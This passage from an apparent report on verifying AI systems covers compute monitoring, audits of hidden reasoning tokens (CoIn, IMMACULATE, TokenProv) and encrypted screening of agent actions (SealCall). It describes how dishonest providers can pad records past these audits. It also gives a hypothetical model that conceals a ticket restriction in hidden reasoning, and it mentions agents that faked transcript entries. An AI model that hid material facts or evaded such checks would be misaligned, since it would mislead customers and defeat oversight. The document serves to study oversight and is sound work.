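
The network tap creates a further risk because it handles the unprotected traffic. The developer has to trust that it won't pass secrets to the auditor, and the auditor has to trust that it won't help the developer cheat. The paper's security analysis assumes that it will do neither. Cankaya proposes an optical splitter that would give the developer a copy of everything the tap sends, so the developer could confirm that it sent only the correct hashes. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a tap of this kind, in which processors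 from both sides check each other.

Other sceptics doubt that monitoring could catch determined cheats even in a known data centre. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers inspections meant to ensure that servers only answer users' questions. Its author would want at least one of three things for these inspections to slow hidden training substantially: tests that account for more than 95% of the servers' computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or repeated computations that leave less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity for hidden messages. The author knows of no prototype that meets any of these standards. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, so wipes every few minutes look unrealistic. He leaves open how much hidden computation would matter.

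*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that states could verify compliance with rules for AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install simple verification devices in the data centres and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run checks on secret data.

These devices can't observe a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit's plan therefore includes monitoring the supply of chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large training run. MIRI considers high-tech ways to track chips as well as the low-tech way of sending inspectors to look at them.

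## Checking hidden reasoning and agent actions

Most of the secrets in the technical cases so far were numbers, such as a model's weights or activations. AI systems also write text that somebody may want to withhold. Providers often show customers a model's answer but not the reasoning it wrote first. An AI agent's proposed actions can contain its user's private information. In both cases, outsiders may want to check text that they aren't allowed to read.

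### Paying for hidden reasoning

Language model providers usually charge by the token, including tokens that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens "as output tokens", according to its documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). One example request used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that the hidden reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the answer.

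Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token Inflation* why providers might hide a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train similar models, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it might contain private information. But hiding it could also let a dishonest provider bill for more tokens than the model produced, without changing the answer the customer receives.

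CoIn, short for "Counting the Invisible", lets an outside auditor check the bill without reading the reasoning:

1. The provider splits the hidden text into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens.
2. It converts every token and every block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a program that the auditor has chosen. A token's embedding joined to its block's embedding is the token's fingerprint.
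3. It hashes the fingerprints into a Merkle tree with one entry per token and sends the auditor the root.
4. A customer who doubts the bill picks about 30% of the blocks at random and 10% of the tokens in each. The provider reveals those fingerprints with their sibling hashes, and the auditor recomputes the root.

A provider that bills for 3,000 tokens therefore needs a tree with 3,000 fingerprints. It could fill the tree with nonsense, so CoIn also tests whether the text is relevant. One small neural network compares the sampled tokens with their block, and another compares the block with the answer. If the scores are too low, the customer picks more blocks, one at a time, until the record passes or no blocks remain. This keeps a single odd block from failing an honest provider, but it also gives a padded record more than one chance to pass.

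### What CoIn catches

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning about medicine, programming, mathematics and general topics, with several kinds of padding. The better version of CoIn detected 94.7% of the padded records when fabricated tokens outnumbered genuine ones three to one, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fabricated.

Repeated audits would make padding easier to detect. If a provider padded every bill by 10%, five independent audits would flag it at least once with probability 1 − 0.599^5, or about 92%. But CoIn also makes mistakes on honest records. On genuine text, the network that compares blocks with answers was wrong about 12% of the time, and the one that compares tokens with blocks was wrong about 17% of the time. A single failed audit is therefore weak evidence, so an auditor would have to compare a provider's failure rate with the rate for honest records.

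Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid because genuine reasoning contains dead ends. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the full text of genuine blocks that CoIn had rejected, and the model also judged 36.7% of them irrelevant. If a record fails completely, the customer can ask the provider to disclose the original text, so an honest provider may have to reveal its reasoning because of an audit error.

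Even a successful audit of an honest record shows the auditor the embeddings of 38% of the blocks on average and less than 4% of the tokens. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to reconstruct the hidden text from this material, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

### A committed record can still be padded

A year later, Hoque and colleagues showed that a provider could inflate its hidden token counts by 1,469% on average without failing either version of CoIn's test. A customer who owed $100 for reasoning would pay about $1,569. The 94.7% detection rate applied only to the kinds of padding that Sun and colleagues had tried.

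CoIn's weakness is that it measures whether text is relevant to the answer, and text can be relevant without having any part in producing the answer. The Merkle root fixes the record but doesn't show that the model produced it while answering the question. The provider also knows how the test works, so it can try out a padded record privately and commit to it only if it passes.

The auditor can make it harder to pass off fabricated blocks by choosing the scoring network after the provider has committed. In one experiment, this reduced the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Luck and colleagues recommended the same change of order for accuracy audits. It solves less of the problem here because relevance is a poor substitute for evidence that the model did the work.

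Hoque and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two other methods. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing*, estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. It learns from examples the provider supplies, and a dishonest provider could raise the estimates by 247%. The other method, by Velasco and colleagues, assumes the customer can read the reasoning. Even then the count is uncertain, because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. For example, "unhappy" might be one token or two. This method looks for overcharging across many requests, but a provider could still inflate the total by about 51% without detection.

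### Tying the bill to the computation

A more reliable audit has to show that the counted tokens came from the model's computation. A trusted execution environment that only counts tokens can't show this for hidden reasoning, because the provider could feed it padded text. Either the hardware has to attest to the model's run, or the provider has to prove the run cryptographically, as FlashProve does for single tokens.

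Proving every reply would take too much computation, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor pose as an ordinary customer and ask for proofs only after receiving the replies. With each reply, the provider commits to the values that determined the reply's tokens. If audited, the provider has to prove that the reply and the token count follow from those values, and report how far the values are from those of the claimed model. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit exposes a dishonest reply only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits would catch the provider with 95% probability.

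The system slowed ordinary service by 1% or less. But the prototype produced its proofs in trusted hardware, and Guo and colleagues tested only whether it catches substituted and compressed models. They argue theoretically that it also catches false token counts. Their analysis assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, so more selective overcharging might go undetected.

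Bills for AI agents are harder to check, because an agent may make many calls to models through a broker. Suppose it makes two calls that cost $1 and $3. The broker could list the $3 receipt twice and leave out the $1 receipt. Both receipts on the bill would be authentic and the total of $6 would add up, but the customer owes only $4.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe an auditing system called TokenProv. The broker and the provider both sign a record of each call when the provider accepts it, and the auditor matches these records one-to-one with the receipts. Either company can send its records directly to the auditor, who may then find that a receipt is missing. But the auditor can't know about a call if nobody submits a record of it.

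TokenProv uses trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof to tie each token count to the model's run. The provider can postpone the proof until somebody audits the call, as long as it commits to the necessary data beforehand. In a test with eight calls and proofs of limited scope, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.20 seconds to less than 9 milliseconds.

### What a correct count leaves unknown

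Even if the provider proves that the model produced all 2,624 hidden tokens, the customer doesn't know whether the model needed that many. Unnecessarily long reasoning increases the bill even when the provider reports usage accurately, and Hoque and colleagues exclude this from their definition of overcharging. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly billed agent may have made redundant calls.

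The count also doesn't show what the model wrote. Suppose a customer asks for the best flight to Rome. In one case, the model compares prices in its hidden reasoning and recommends the cheapest flight. In another, it notes in its hidden reasoning that the ticket is non-refundable and decides not to mention this. The two texts could be the same length, and both are relevant to the answer, so an audit of the bill would treat them alike. Only someone who read the reasoning would discover the omission.

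### Screening an action without reading it

The other kind of withheld text belongs to the users of AI agents. Before an agent sends an email or changes a file, its operator may want a specialist company to check that the action is safe. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent that is allowed to read internal prices but to send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To check a proposed email, the specialist would normally need the user's instructions, the recipient, the text and its source, so the operator would have to disclose its internal prices and its customer's identity.

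Their system, SealCall, avoids this with homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it.

A toy version can add two secret numbers. Working modulo 100, the owner hides 3 and 5 by adding the random numbers 40 and 71, and sends 43 and 76 to the service. The service adds them, gets 119, which is 19 modulo 100, and returns 19. The owner subtracts 40 + 71 = 111 and gets −92, which is 8 modulo 100. The service has computed 3 + 5 without learning either number or the answer. This version needs a new random number for every input and can only add. SealCall uses the CKKS scheme, which needs only one secret key, can also multiply, and works with decimals, but introduces tiny errors.

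SealCall relies on a controller, a program on the user's side that the user trusts. It screens each action as follows:

1. The controller stops the proposed action before it takes effect and selects the parts of the agent's history that relate to it.
2. It turns the instructions, the action and the selected history into a vector, a list of numbers such as 256 decimals.
3. It encrypts the vector and sends it to the screening service.
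4. The service compares the vector with encrypted vectors of known unsafe actions and returns the encrypted similarities.
5. The controller decrypts the similarities and blocks the action if the highest one reaches a threshold.
6. Otherwise, it confirms that the action hasn't changed since the check and lets the agent proceed.

The similarity is a dot product, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With vectors of two numbers, the proposed action might be (0.6, 0.8), and the known unsafe actions might be (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The similarities are 0.6×0.8 + 0.8×0.6 = 0.96 and 0.6×1 + 0.8×0 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.9, the controller blocks the action because 0.96 exceeds it.

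### Accuracy and delay

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 actions from two public collections, 535 of which were labelled unsafe. They report an F1 score of 0.840, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of blocked actions that were unsafe. SealCall blocked 11% of the safe actions, which, given its F1 score, implies that it caught about 83% of the unsafe ones.

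Encryption didn't reduce accuracy, since the encrypted and unencrypted calculations led to the same decision in all 760 comparisons across several scoring methods. The choice of scoring method affected accuracy more. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same inputs and was also about four times faster in a test of encrypted scoring. An advantage of SealCall's method is that the controller can see which known unsafe action the new one resembled.

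Screening programs that read the plain text had mixed results. On a subset of 416 actions, StepGuard scored 0.882 and another screening program scored 0.411, compared with 0.837 for SealCall. The comparison is rough because the screening programs may have been trained on some of the test cases.

The encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds per action, compared with about 19 microseconds without encryption. Preparing the vector brought the total delay to 0.663 seconds, and a real service would add network time. An agent that took 50 actions would wait about 33 seconds longer. This seems acceptable for sending emails or changing business records, though not for tasks that need very fast responses.

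The accuracy figures probably overstate how well SealCall identifies what the user has allowed, because the tool's name alone is evidently enough to predict many of the answers in this collection. At a setting intended to block at most 10% of safe actions, SealCall scored 0.812, while a simple classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846.

A harder test kept the action and history the same and changed what the user had authorised, such as the permitted recipient or purpose. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 sets of four cases, two safe and two unsafe. Neither SealCall nor any other method they tested got all four cases right in any set. Tossing a coin for each case would get about five sets right. The sets are artificial, but they test whether a method can tell if a particular recipient may have a particular document, which is what the office agent's operator needs to know.

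### What the operator still has to trust

The controller reads everything, holds the key, builds the vector and decides what the agent may do. If it leaves an important instruction out of the vector, the service can't correct the omission. Every action must also pass through the controller, or the agent could act without screening.

The operator also has to trust the service to calculate honestly. Encryption prevents the service from reading the action, but a dishonest service could return a false similarity that makes a dangerous action look safe. Luo and colleagues note that the service would have to prove that its calculation was correct to rule this out. Even with encryption, the service can see when and how often the agent asks for a check.

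SealCall doesn't produce a certificate for outside parties, so a regulator couldn't confirm that the controller had screened an action or that it had acted on the result. The operator could run the controller in trusted hardware and publish attestations of its decisions, but the regulator would then have to trust the chip.

Secrecy also removes one benefit of using a specialist. Security companies learn about new threats by seeing what happens to many customers. A service that sees only encrypted vectors can't notice that ten customers' agents have started making the same strange request, so it has to find its examples of unsafe actions elsewhere.

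### Which questions need a reader

CoIn tests whether hidden text is relevant, and SealCall tests whether an action resembles known unsafe ones. Their designers had to choose these tests in advance, so both systems can miss a problem that nobody anticipated. A person reading the same record might notice it. For example, investigators of OpenAI's agents found faked entries when they read the transcripts.

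An automatic check works best when people can agree beforehand on which records it covers and on an exact rule for judging them. For example, a program can check every record to see whether the provider billed for the tokens the model produced, or whether the agent spent more than $500 or emailed anyone outside an approved list. A proof or an attestation can then certify the results without revealing the text.

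Other questions depend on what the text means in context, such as whether an agent did what its user wanted or whether a model misled a customer. Developers can train a program to estimate the answer, but a certificate would establish only that the program gave a particular score. The tests with changed instructions show that such a score may have little to do with the question.

The question "Is there anything here that should worry us?" is harder still, because it contains no rule that a program could apply. That makes it useless as the statement for a cryptographic proof, but a human reviewer could reasonably be asked it, and a language model in a trusted execution environment could try to answer it. A yes-or-no verdict from the model would reveal very little about the record, but a free-form report of its findings could disclose the information that was meant to stay secret.

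Readers are slow, so operators need to choose which records to send them. CoIn brings in a reader only when a record fails the automatic check, so this reading won't reveal problems that the check misses. Operators should therefore also send readers some records chosen at random. As with the sampled audits of model runs, a few hundred transcripts would probably include a problem that affects 1% of all transcripts, but probably not one that affects one in 10,000. The reader might also fail to recognise a problem that is in the sample. Once a reader has identified a new problem, somebody may be able to write a check for it and run it on all the other transcripts, including any old ones the operator has kept.
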